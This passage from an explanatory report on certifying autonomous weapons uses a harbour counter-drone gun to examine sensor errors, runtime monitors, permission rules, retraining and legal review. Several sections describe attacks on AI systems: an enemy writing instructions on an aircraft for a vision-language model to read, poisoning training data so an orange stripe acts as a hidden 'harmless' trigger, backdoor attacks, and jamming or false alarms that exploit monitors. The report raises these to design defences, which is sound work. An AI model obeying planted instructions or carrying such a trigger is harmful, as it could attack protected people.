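$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 = 0.001081,$$

or 1 in 925. The shared errors are only a tenth of each sensor's total, but they make the combination almost 11 times worse.

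Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help. It would bring the rate to about 1 in 1,000, whereas three independent sensors would bring it to 1 in a million. Reducing the shared portion from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would help far more, bringing the rate for two sensors to about 1 in 5,000.

It's hard to show that the shared portion is so small. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 1 per cent, engineers would need to examine 299 errors by one sensor and find no shared cause. At one error per 100 aircraft, collecting those errors would take about 29,900 encounters. About three of the 299 would coincide with an error by the other sensor by chance, so the engineers would also have to determine whether each coincidence had a shared cause.

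Requiring both sensors to agree also makes the gun miss more intruders. If each sensor independently misses 5 per cent of them, 9.75 per cent will be missed by at least one sensor, nearly twice the harbour's limit. The "ask" rule recovers some of these if the operator answers in time.

### From perception errors to a claim about the whole system

Repeated looks by one sensor have the same problem. A rule might allow the gun to fire only after three consecutive looks give the label "target". If each look were independently wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance of three wrong labels in a row would be one in a million. But consecutive looks, like the video frames discussed earlier, tend to repeat the same error.

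Testers can measure this. Say the system wrongly labels 2 of 200 protected aircraft on the first look. In a separate set of 100 recordings that begin with a wrong label, the next label is wrong 50 times. If the chance of an error depends only on the previous label, the best estimate for three in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 400. The samples are small, though, and 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two rates extend to 3.6 and 60 per cent. The worst case is therefore

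$$0.0357 \times 0.602^2 \approx 0.013,$$

or about 1 in 77.

Peper and colleagues automate this kind of calculation for larger problems. They divide the possible situations into tiles, measure the perception errors in each tile and turn them into probability ranges. They combine these ranges with the known control rules, and a probabilistic model checker looks for the combination of probabilities that is worst for safety.

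In one simulation, a vehicle had to reach a point without hitting a barrier or taking too long. The model had 576 tiles, with 200 position estimates for each, and guaranteed a 69 per cent chance of success from the starting point. Such guarantees can be very cautious. In a later comparison, the guaranteed chance was only 58 per cent, although the vehicle succeeded in every simulated run. A low guarantee may simply reflect tiles that are too large. In another comparison, halving the tiles' width raised the guarantee from 3.6 per cent to 99.98 per cent with the same vehicle and sensors.

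Peper and colleagues score how well the model fits a new environment by taking the median score across its tiles, because tiles with little data can make the worst score misleadingly low. That is reasonable for a simulated vehicle, but up to half the tiles could score below the median, and an enemy would try to attack a weapon from those. A certifier should also ask for the worst tiles' scores, and for more data from tiles that have little.

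### Learned policies and generative models

Explicit rules are easy to check only while there are few of them. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe how the decision logic for a self-driving car can start with fewer than five states and grow into three interacting state machines with more than 20 states each as engineers add fixes for unusual cases. They consider the resulting 8,000-plus combinations almost impossible to analyse or debug. A model checker might still be able to check them all, but the people who have to approve the rules may no longer understand them.

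A learned policy replaces the rules with a network that developers train by rewarding good outcomes. It may do better at difficult tasks, such as choosing the order in which to engage ten aircraft. But the reward contains decisions that somebody should have made openly. If developers give 1 point for hitting an intruder, deduct 100 for hitting a protected aircraft and give nothing for waiting, the best policy fires whenever the chance that the target is an intruder exceeds 100/101, or about 99 per cent. If they deduct only 20 points, it fires at just over 95 per cent. Neither penalty rules out an attack on a protected aircraft, so the negative requirements still need separate enforcement.

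A learned policy can at least have a small input, and one that takes a dozen numbers instead of a whole image is much easier to check with the neural-network verifiers described earlier.

Generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are harder to verify. They can accept almost any text, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word messages, so nobody can test every way to phrase an order. The model may respond differently to two messages that mean the same thing. Developers also often add randomness to its choice of words, so even the same message can produce different answers. Many models accept images too, so an enemy might write instructions on an aircraft for the model to read.

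Engineers could limit the model's output to the harbour's four actions and check each one against the explicit rules. The rules would then block any attack outside the zone, but they would not show whether the model had chosen sensibly among the attacks they permit.

### The 2026 dispute over frontier models

The reliability of such models became a public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called today's frontier AI systems "simply not reliable enough" for weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved, and said that such weapons need guardrails that do not yet exist. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and said that fully autonomous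 ones may prove critical to national defence. By his account, Anthropic offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department did not accept.

According to Amodei, the department would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* reports that the Pentagon had begun designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would forbid defence contractors from using its software. One can reasonably argue that the government should decide which lawful uses are acceptable, because the government, not the supplier, answers for military operations. Amodei agrees that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

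The two sides were largely arguing about different things. Officials do not appear to have published a case that frontier models are reliable enough for this use, and Amodei's statement contains no test results showing that they aren't. His claim is plausible because generative models are hard to verify, but it concerned the models of early 2026 and came from one party to a contract dispute. A certifier would need error rates for a specific version of a model in a specific role. The dispute has little bearing on a weapon like Phalanx, which can fire automatically without a frontier model.

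### Monitors and the X-62A

If engineers cannot prove that a decision component will behave as intended, they can add a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks stated conditions during use and can restrict or stop the system. For example, in December 2022, the US Air Force and DARPA let AI agents fly the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. According to DARPA (2023), a safety pilot on board could take control if anything went wrong, and the agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

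The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, describes a second safeguard, a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within safe bounds. This core system was first proven in the late 1990s, and engineers left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022, so they could change the agents without also trusting a new safety system.

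According to Edwards Air Force Base, high risk and a lack of independent control historically kept machine learning out of such aircraft. During the dogfights over the base, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. This is encouraging, but it does not show how close the aircraft came to its limits or how often the automatic trips acted. DARPA's programme manager said in a statement reported by DefenseScoop that the December flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. The flights also used simulated adversaries and weapons, so they are no evidence that the agents could tell a lawful target from a protected one.

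### Monitoring the harbour system

The simplest monitors check measurements against fixed boundaries. In the harbour, such a monitor could compare the barrel's bearing with the direction of the ferry terminal and cut the firing circuit if the two come too close. If the barrel turns at 60 degrees a second and the circuit takes a tenth of a second to open, the barrel can move 6 degrees in that time, so the monitor has to act at least 6 degrees before the limit.

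Fisher, Collins and colleagues suggest giving a system's monitors two models. The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the system's certification, and the self model describes how each part should behave. If the self model specifies 20 updates a second from a sensor and only 10 arrive, the system can infer a fault, then alert the operator or rely on other sensors. A sensor that sends wrong data at the right rate is harder to detect. For example, a visibility meter stuck at 5 kilometres would make the harbour appear to be within the certified limits while fog rolled in. A second meter, or a camera pointed at a distant buoy, could expose the fault.

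Other monitors detect unfamiliar inputs. A common method compares the recogniser's internal values for a new image with its values for the training images, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Suppose 10,000 objects pass in a season and 50 are of unfamiliar types. A monitor that detects 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will raise 45 correct alarms and 199 false ones, and miss 5 unfamiliar objects. With more than four false alarms for every correct one, the operator may start to ignore them. If each alarm locks the gun for a minute, the false alarms will disable it for just over three hours in the season. That is probably acceptable, unless an enemy learns how to trigger false alarms.

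False alarms also accumulate when a system has many monitors. If an aircraft had 200 limits, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of tripping wrongly on a flight, about 18 per cent of flights would have at least one false trip.

Missed warnings are worse for a weapon, and a monitor's overall detection rate can understate how often they occur. Suppose the recogniser wrongly identifies 1 in 1,000 crewed aircraft as targets. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of those errors, the rate would fall to 1 in 10,000. But the recogniser may make most of its mistakes on aircraft that closely resemble its training images of targets, and a monitor that checks for unfamiliar images would tend to miss these. If the monitor caught only 30 per cent of the errors, the rate would be about 1 in 1,430. Testers therefore need to measure the monitor on the recogniser's actual errors.

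After an alarm, a simpler mode has to take over. The harbour's fallback could point the barrel at a stretch of empty water, keep tracking the aircraft and alert the operator. It has so few states that engineers can check all of them. They also need to verify the switch between the two modes, because the fallback won't help if the main software can delay it.

### Taking permission away and giving it back

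When a monitor detects a problem, it withdraws some of the system's permissions. The rules for restoring them matter just as much. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose permission immediately when the evidence for it fails, and regain it slowly. Otherwise, a loitering munition that has lost its datalink and satellite navigation could return to full permission after a single good position update.

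A measurement that hovers around a limit can also make permission switch on and off repeatedly, which Oktenli calls "flapping". The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for withdrawing and restoring permission. The harbour gun could lock when visibility falls below 3 kilometres and unlock only after visibility has stayed above 3.5 kilometres for five minutes.

Oktenli's process has four parts:

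1. Developers define the evidence that each kind of action requires, from navigating to attacking.
2. They write separate rules for losing and regaining permission. Regaining it may require good data over a period, confirmation from an independent source or a new decision by the operator.
3. They tie each permission to the evidence behind it, so that it expires if the target track, the sensor data or the software version changes.
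4. Testers attack the recovery rules, for instance with pulses of jamming, and record which permissions the weapon has at each moment.

The third part would prevent the mistake in the harbour's draft rules, because the operator's approval would expire when the friendly reply arrived. The fourth part fills a gap in current testing. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 already requires tests of AI-enabled weapons to cover electronic attack, adversarial inputs and degraded states, but Oktenli notes that it does not explicitly make permission over time a standard measurement.

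Slow recovery has a drawback that he only partly addresses. The harbour gun holds fire after two seconds without a link. If it needs ten seconds of unbroken contact to recover, an enemy can jam the link for three seconds, stop for nine and repeat. The gun never regains permission, although the jammer transmits only a quarter of the time. With immediate recovery, the same pulses would lock the gun for just one second in every twelve, but the enemy could influence when it was free to fire. Requiring a new decision by the operator is a compromise. If the operator can restore permission three seconds after the link returns, the gun is available for eight seconds in every twelve.

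Oktenli considers an enemy who jams continuously to create a safe area. He answers that firing on bad evidence would not defeat the jamming, and that designers should decide beforehand which functions a jammed weapon keeps. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow a target or return to a set area. It might even keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree. For the harbour gun, tracking without firing helps only if another defence can use the track.

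### When stopping is unsafe

A safety system can create a hazard. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving vehicle with three functions. One planned its path, another slowed it down if it strayed from the path and came too close to an obstacle, and the third limited how fast it could steer at low speed. When the vehicle had to make a tight turn near a concrete barrier, the steering limit made it run wide, so the safety function slowed it down. The steering limit became stricter at the lower speed, and the vehicle could get stuck, stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The logic was sound, but the engineers had chosen incompatible parameters, which testing each function separately would not have revealed.

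The harbour system needs similar checks on what happens after a stop command. A warning that comes after the gun fires cannot stop the shell during its two-second flight. An interceptor with its own guidance can still abort. Destroying it over open water may be safe, but doing so half a second later could drop fragments on the quay. Locking the gun is sometimes more dangerous than leaving it able to fire. If the link fails while an intruder is heading for a full ferry terminal, the fallback of locking the gun protects any friendly aircraft nearby but leaves the passengers exposed.

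Engineers can include these cases in the model and check that every state has a permitted way out. Before the gun enters service, the authority has to decide whether the passengers or the aircraft should bear more of the risk, because engineers cannot derive that from the model.

A loitering munition is still in the air after a stop command, so it needs somewhere safe to go. If a monitor withdraws permission while the munition is over a town, the munition might fly to an empty disposal area, provided that it has enough fuel and can still navigate. If the monitor withdrew permission because satellite navigation had failed, the munition may be unable to find that area. Its designers would then need another way to navigate, or a mission that never takes it over the town.

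## Handling systems that learn or are updated after approval

The tests and proofs described so far concern a frozen model. If the harbour's developers retrain the recogniser a week after its approval, the certificate still names the old version, and nobody has tested the new one. Continual learning means changing a model with new data after its first approval, either during a mission or between missions. Militaries have good reason to want it because attackers change their aircraft and tactics, but every change to the model puts some of the evidence for its approval in doubt.

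### Learning in the field, at the factory and across a fleet

A system that learns during a mission adjusts its own parameters as it operates. The harbour recogniser might adapt to one evening's glare by treating its most confident labels as correct and training on them. Nobody can test each new version before the gun uses it, because a version may last only a few seconds. The system also gets very little correction. If the gun destroys a harmless aircraft, nothing in the sensor data shows that the aircraft was harmless, so the system may train on the mistake as a success.

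Retraining between missions gives people time to intervene. Operators send their recordings to the developers, who label them, train a new version of the system and test it before loading it into the weapon. The old certificate does not cover this version either, but the version does not change while the developers test it.

With a central update, the developers load the same new version into every copy of the weapon. If 40 harbours use the system, a bad update gives all 40 the same fault on the same day, and an enemy who discovers it in one harbour can exploit it in the other 39. Letting each harbour retrain its own copy would avoid this, but after a month there could be 40 different versions. Testing each one with 2,995 clean encounters would take 119,800 encounters, and an accident in one harbour would reveal little about the others. Two guns covering the same channel might disagree about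 the same aircraft. A staged release is a reasonable compromise. The developers could run the update in two harbours with the guns disconnected, compare its decisions with the old version's for a week, and only then load it everywhere.

### Why a network forgets

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a network on something new makes it lose an ability it had already learned. Training reduces only the error on the current data and does nothing to protect what the network learned from earlier data.

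A model with a single parameter $w$ can show the effect. Suppose its error is $(w-2)^2$ on the old types of aircraft and $(w-5)^2$ on the new types. The first round of training sets $w$ to 2, where the error on the old types is zero. If the developers then train only on the new types, $w$ moves to 5 and the error on the old types rises to 9.

Developers can mix old images into the new training data, or add a penalty for moving parameters that mattered for the old task. In this model, both amount to minimising

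$$(w-5)^2+\lambda\,(w-2)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight given to the old types. With $\lambda = 1$, the best value of $w$ is 3.5 and both errors are 2.25. With $\lambda = 4$, it is 2.6, so the error on the old types is only 0.36, but the error on the new ones is 5.76. A real network has millions of parameters, so a setting that handles both groups well may exist. To look for it, developers need the old data or a record of which parameters mattered, and the authority should therefore require them to keep the original training images for as long as the weapon is in service.

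### Wrong and poisoned data

New data can do harm even if nobody intends it. Suppose the port buys a fixed-wing survey aircraft with a 2.5-metre wingspan that flies 20 times a week, and the recogniser labels it a target with a confidence of 0.97. If the system trains on its own confident labels, a month of flights adds 80 recordings of a friendly aircraft to the examples of targets, which further raises the network's confidence in the wrong label.

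In a poisoning attack, an enemy plants misleading examples in the training data. It might fly cheap, unarmed aircraft with an orange stripe past the breakwater every day until the port's staff label them all harmless. After retraining, the network may classify any aircraft with an orange stripe as harmless, and the enemy can paint one on an armed aircraft. The usual tests would probably miss this because none of the test aircraft has a stripe. The French Defense Ethics Committee lists poisoned training data among the vulnerabilities of machine learning, along with backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger makes a system misbehave.

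Developers can reduce the danger of planted training examples by recording who collected and labelled each image and by limiting how much of the data comes from any one source. They can also run the old and new versions of the system on the latest recordings and examine every object whose label changed. A group of striped aircraft that had all changed from "target" to "harmless" would be hard to overlook. An opposing team could test these checks by trying to get planted examples past them.

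### How an average can hide a dangerous update

An update can make the recogniser better overall and much worse at something important. In this example, crewed aircraft make up 5 per cent of the test set:

| Objects | Share of the test set | Correct before the update | Correct after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 5% | 96% | 80% |
| Everything else | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| All objects | 100% | 96% | 97.1% |

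The new average is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 80 = 97.1 per cent. In a test set of 10,000 objects, total errors fall from 400 to 290, which a developer could honestly report as an improvement. But the number of misidentified crewed aircraft rises from 20 to 100.

Regression testing repeats old tests on a new version to check that what worked before still works. For the harbour, the testers should check each new version in every important condition against the separate limits for each kind of object. They should also list every object that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. In this example, the list would include at least 80 crewed aircraft, and someone looking through the pictures might notice that most are helicopters seen from below.

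These tests also need enough examples of the rare groups. With only 50 crewed aircraft in the test set, the testers might reject any update that misidentifies more than five of them. This rule would wrongly reject about 1.4 per cent of updates that still had the old 4 per cent error rate, and wrongly pass 4.8 per cent of updates with a 20 per cent error rate.

### Testing every update

A 5 per cent risk of a wrong pass may be tolerable for one update, but it adds up. If the developers submitted an unacceptable update every week and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one got through in a year would be

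$$1-0.95^{52} \approx 93\%.$$

Assuming that every update is unacceptable is pessimistic. If only one in ten were unacceptable, the chance would be about 23 per cent, which is still high for a gun beside a ferry terminal.

Repeating the full 2,995 encounters every week would take 155,740 encounters a year. At 20 a day, one test range can run 7,300 a year, so the programme would need more than 21 ranges working every day. Each weekly test would still carry a 5 per cent risk of a wrong pass. Keeping the risk for the whole year at 5 per cent would require about 99.9 per cent confidence in each test, or roughly 6,900 clean encounters a week.

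Testers can save a lot of this work by replaying recordings, since a computer can run a new recogniser on last year's flights in a few hours. But developers who see the results every week will gradually fit the network to those particular flights. And if the software steers the camera, the recordings contain only what the camera saw under the old version, so they can't show what happens when the new version points it somewhere else. Each update therefore also needs some new flights, preferably under the conditions in which it was meant to improve performance.

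### A frozen model also gets worse

Refusing all updates would keep the original evidence valid for the original conditions, but the enemy would change those conditions. Suppose the harbour system misses 5 per cent of the attacking aircraft it was trained on and 50 per cent of a new model. Each month, the attackers replace another tenth of their fleet with the new model. With its parameters unchanged, the system misses 9.5 per cent of attackers after one month, almost twice the authority's limit. After four months, it misses 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 50 = 23 per cent.

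A slow approval does more harm when attackers come more often. If five come each week, a system that misses 23 per cent of them lets through 0.9 more per week than one that misses 5 per cent. If an update would bring that improvement but takes 12 weeks to approve, about 11 more attackers get through during the wait.

A hurried update can also kill people. If skipping the long tests carries a 10 per cent risk that the rate of false engagements rises from 1 in 1,000 encounters to 1 in 100, an open port with 140 protected aircraft a week would have an average of 1.5 additional false engagements over 12 weeks. In a closed port, where the gun is on for eight hours a day and encounters about 11 stray aircraft a week, the average would be 0.12. Closing the port therefore makes a fast update much easier to justify.

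*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), from the Munich research institute fortiss, makes the general case for fast updates. It describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which militaries buy hardware over decades but patch software every few weeks or months, and may need to update AI models within hours. It cites field experience in Ukraine as showing that revising software quickly and updating how autonomous systems behave can influence battles within months. Its example is AI-enabled navigation for drones. This supports the need for fast updates in general, but it does not establish how often anyone in Ukraine retrains a target recogniser, or how many errors the hurried versions made. The institute also offers itself as a technical partner for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

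### American pressure for speed

The Pentagon is moving in the same direction with Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote in October that their goal was "a system built to adapt at scale", and that the department would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which weapons to expand or cut. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes plans for an acquisition process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

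Combat is a useful test of whether a weapon stops attackers, because the ones it misses cause damage, but it is poor at revealing false engagements. If the weapon shoots down a harmless aircraft that sinks in a harbour, people may never discover the mistake, in which case the engagement will count as a success in the weapon's record.

*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons, such as the harbour gun, as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon task force. It is fair to record this risk, as the 11 additional attackers show. But officials will have a stronger incentive to approve quickly unless they must also record the risk of approving a bad update.

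In June, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the planned revision of the directive on autonomous weapons, asking what would reduce the risks if the revision accelerated fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Monitoring after deployment is already in some doubt. The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI encourage it but are not binding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey is a warning sign, but some of the projects were at an early stage and the department has more than 300, so it can't show how common the problem is across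 the department. Without monitoring, nobody will notice if a frozen model gets worse or an update fails.

### Five responses

An authority can respond to these problems in several ways, and it can combine them. The table shows how each one applies when a new attacking aircraft arrives at the harbour.

| Response | What may change after approval | What the harbour could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
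| Frozen model | Nothing in the model | Change tactics or use another weapon | Misses increase as attackers adapt |
| Learning kept offline | The model, between missions | Retrain on recordings and test the new version | It may take weeks |
| Re-testing after each change | Anything, if the tests suit the change | Choose tests for the new version | Someone has to judge which tests are enough |
| Changes approved in advance | Only what the plan lists | Update quickly if the aircraft fits an approved target type | A plan cannot list surprises |
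| Dynamic certification | The approved uses and conditions | Narrow the mission until there is better evidence | Some of the evidence comes from real use |

### Keeping learning offline

The French committee advises keeping machine learning offline. It warns that a system that learns during a mission without proper control could behave in unexpected ways outside its intended use. It also worries that new abilities could create a gap between what the weapon can do, what commanders intend and what their troops have trained for. For example, a harbour operator who believes the gun ignores four-rotor aircraft might allow one to fly an inspection, unaware that the gun learned to attack them an hour earlier.

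The advice is not an absolute ban. The committee accepts the study of new tactics during a battle, and in one guideline it asks for clear conditions under which a system may learn during a mission, but it does not supply them. One sensible condition would be to let the system learn only things that engineers can check in advance. The harbour gun could estimate the crosswind from where its shells land and store the result as a single number between fixed limits. Engineers can test the aim across that whole range before the mission, which they cannot do for a recogniser that can change millions of parameters.

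Civil aviation is also cautious. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, not systems that learn in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing, as separate problems. Aviation can wait for better methods more easily than a military at war can, because an airliner has no enemy that studies its vision system and changes its appearance in response.

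Keeping learning offline prevents unseen changes, but each new version still needs its own evidence, so the authority must decide how much re-testing to require.

### Re-testing under the American directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires testing of any change made to a weapon after its first operational tests, to ensure that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools whenever feasible. They must also look for new operating states, meaning new combinations of the values that describe the system's status. Each new or revised state needs additional tests suited to it. If an update alters which state can follow which, the whole system may need another round of operational testing. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how much of this testing a programme must do.

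This works well for explicit rules. If engineers gave the harbour system a fifth action, such as "warn by radio", the list of states would grow, and the testers would know where to look. But retraining the recogniser would leave the four actions and the possible steps between them unchanged, even if the new version misidentified five times as many crewed aircraft. Testers who looked only for new states would miss the extra errors, so they also need the limits described earlier for each kind of object.

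A weapon could easily pass the directive's test for rapid reprogramming even if there is no fast way to check the result. If the harbour's developers can retrain the network in six hours but need three months to test it, the authority should probably fund test flights and recordings before it funds faster training.

New Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. These rules mainly concern code that AI helps to write, but a certifier would need the same record for a retrained recogniser. Without it, nobody could tell which of 40 harbours using the recogniser had received a version trained on poisoned data.

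### Approving changes in advance

US rules for medical devices offer a faster route. Since the end of 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, the plan for a device that uses AI should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

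A plan for the harbour system might contain these rules:

1. The developers may retrain the recogniser to detect the approved target type better, but they may not add a target type or extend the area, weather or hours of use.
2. They may use only recordings with a known source and labels from two people who worked separately.
3. The new version must meet the fixed limits for each kind of protected aircraft, on recordings and on new flights that the developers have not seen.
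4. An independent tester runs the tests. If the new version fails, the old one stays in service.
5. The developers may submit at most 12 updates a year, and the operator must be able to return to the previous version within ten minutes.

The fourth and fifth rules limit how often an unacceptable version can pass. If all 12 updates in a year were unacceptable and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 46 per cent. With 52 weekly updates, it would be 93 per cent.

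The limits in the third rule have to stay fixed. If each update only had to be within half a percentage point of the previous one, the error rate for crewed aircraft could rise from 4 to 10 per cent over 12 updates, even though every update passed. The testers should therefore compare each version with the one the authority originally approved.

Some changes are much safer to approve in advance than others. Adding the port's new survey aircraft to the gun's no-attack list can only prevent shots, as long as the list is separate and cannot affect anything else. The gun might then fail to fire on an attacker that copies the survey aircraft's appearance, but the change should not cause new false engagements, whereas adding a target type can cause them immediately.

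The comparison with medicine is limited because the harbour's attackers, unlike patients' bodies, may adapt to defeat the system by switching to something the plan does not cover. If they start using four-rotor aircraft, the plan does not permit a response, and the authority has to make a new decision. Requiring that decision is probably right, given the risk to the port's inspection aircraft.

### Widening and narrowing the approval

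*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes revising a system's approval as evidence comes in. The certificate lists each permitted use together with the context in which it is permitted. Engineers start with laboratory tests and a model of how the system might fail. They then test the system under close control in deliberately difficult real conditions to find where it stops working. In the last stage, the system operates in its permitted contexts under careful monitoring. Engineers can return to an earlier stage at any time.

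One of their examples is a delivery drone that has to land on the spot if it loses its wireless link, and might land on a delivery robot. City buildings block the signal more often than suburban ones. Engineers can leave the probability of losing the link on a trip as an unknown, $p$, and calculate which values are acceptable. If the robot is underneath in 1 per cent of such landings, the chance of a collision is $0.01p$ per trip. An authority that accepts one collision in 10,000 trips would approve the drone wherever $p$ is at most 1 per cent. That might allow flights in the suburb but not in the city. Alternatively, the designers could change the rules so that the drone lands only on roofs.

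*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024), a later chapter on the same idea, describes a drone that starts in rural areas by day and gradually qualifies to fly in towns or at night. The authority can also restrict or revoke permission if performance gets worse or a new risk appears.

For a weapon, the most useful part is the ability to narrow the approval quickly. If the harbour system starts to miss a new aircraft at dusk, the authority can withdraw permission for dusk the same day, before the network is retrained. Widening the approval is harder, because two months without a false engagement in daylight are weak evidence of how the system will perform at dusk, and the final stage would expose people in the harbour to a gun that is still partly on trial. The developers could reduce this exposure by testing with the gun disconnected, but few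 attackers would appear in such a trial.

Both works cite the FDA's practice of approving drugs first for narrow uses and later for broader ones, which helps to show that staged approval is practical. But a drug stays the same molecule as its permitted uses grow, whereas a learning system may change at the same time as its operating conditions. Suppose the harbour system receives a new recogniser and permission to work at dusk in the same week. If errors then rise, nobody will know which change caused it. The authority should approve one change and wait for the results before considering the other.

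### A Navy experiment with retraining

Researchers at a US Navy aircraft centre have built a prototype that monitors and retrains itself (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, 2023). The eventual aim is to track aircraft on the decks of carriers and amphibious assault ships. Several small networks classify each image, and a manager program weights their answers by the estimated reliability of each. A monitor checks for unfamiliar images and signs of forgetting. The prototype trains a second set of parameters in the background. It swaps in the new set only if that set meets the required standards and the current one does not, or if the new set is better and the settings allow the swap. A person must approve the swap unless this requirement is turned off in the settings.

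The researchers tested the prototype on small grey pictures of handwritten digits, rotated by different amounts to imitate changing conditions. They trained one network on 80 images rotated by up to 10 degrees and tested it on 1,000. The network was right every time for digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent of the time for those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. Random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

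The researchers then trained a group of networks on rotations of up to 20 degrees and rotated the incoming images by increasing angles. Retraining made no significant difference when the images changed quickly, by 10 degrees per step, but it kept accuracy higher when they changed slowly, provided that the system also replaced its old data quickly. The monitor correctly raised an alarm for the versions that did not retrain or that replaced their data slowly. The paper gives the slow rate as 5 to 20 degrees per step, a range that includes the fast rate, so it is hard to tell what rate of change the method can handle. The researchers also ran each set of trials only three times.

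The results suggest that retraining can help with gradual changes, but they are weak evidence for a weapon, partly because nobody was trying to deceive the system. In real use, incoming images have no labels, so the monitor cannot measure accuracy directly and relies on measures of trust such as the network's confidence. Confidence tended to fall along with accuracy in these trials, but the Air Force's target recogniser had high confidence while it was mostly wrong. The researchers also designed a component to predict future performance and another to certify the system, but left evaluating both for later work.

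*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists certification over a system's whole life among the open research challenges. It suggests keeping the written assumptions about each component under version control, and revising them whenever the model, its training data or its conditions of use change. For the harbour, the record might state that version 14 of the recogniser assumes at least 3 kilometres of visibility and a camera from a particular manufacturer. Replacing the camera would automatically call that version's evidence into question. Sofia and colleagues place the demonstration of incremental certification between 2027 and 2029, so certifiers can't yet rely on an established method for approving a weapon piece by piece as it changes.

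### When a change needs a new legal review

Retraining may change a weapon's behavior enough to affect whether its use is lawful, even if the weapon looks the same. Article 36 covers "new" weapons but sets no threshold for how much an update must change a weapon before it counts as new.

The American directive requires legal reviews of intended modifications as well as purchases, without setting a minimum size for a modification. Read literally, this could include weekly retraining. A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Enemy adaptation does not trigger this senior review if nobody has modified the weapon, although the directive separately requires monitoring for changes in the environment that call for more tests.

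France repeats its legal review of a weapon in service if ageing or new technology changes the weapon's functions in a way that could cast doubt on the earlier opinion. The French committee also wants a complete review whenever developers build decision-making autonomy into a lethal weapon, especially for identifying targets or opening fire. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews goes further than the French rule and includes weapons modified after passing a review.

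The broad position is difficult to combine with frequent updates. A full review of all 52 versions in a year would leave the lawyers little time to examine any of them properly. The narrower positions depend on someone recognising which changes matter. For the harbour, a workable division might be:

| Change | New legal review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A correction to the clock, with identical decisions in all tests | No | Nothing relevant to the law has changed |
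| Retraining on the approved target type, within all error limits | Usually no, but the lawyers receive the results | The earlier opinion still fits |
| A higher error rate for crewed aircraft | Yes | The earlier opinion relied on the lower rate |
| Four-rotor aircraft as targets | Yes | The gun could now attack the port's own aircraft |
| Permission to learn during a mission | Yes | The lawyers can no longer review a fixed version |

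Changing the instructions for using a weapon can matter as much as changing its software. Tan points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If a commander drops the rule that an operator must choose each target, such a weapon operates autonomously without any software update. The directive makes senior commanders responsible for preventing this unless the weapon has the necessary approval.

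Reviewers can make the division easier to apply by putting numbers in their original opinion. If they approve the harbour system on the basis that it mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 crewed aircraft for targets, the engineers can measure that error rate for each new version and hold back any update that does not meet that standard until the lawyers have reviewed it.

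## Weighing the evidence and deciding on approval

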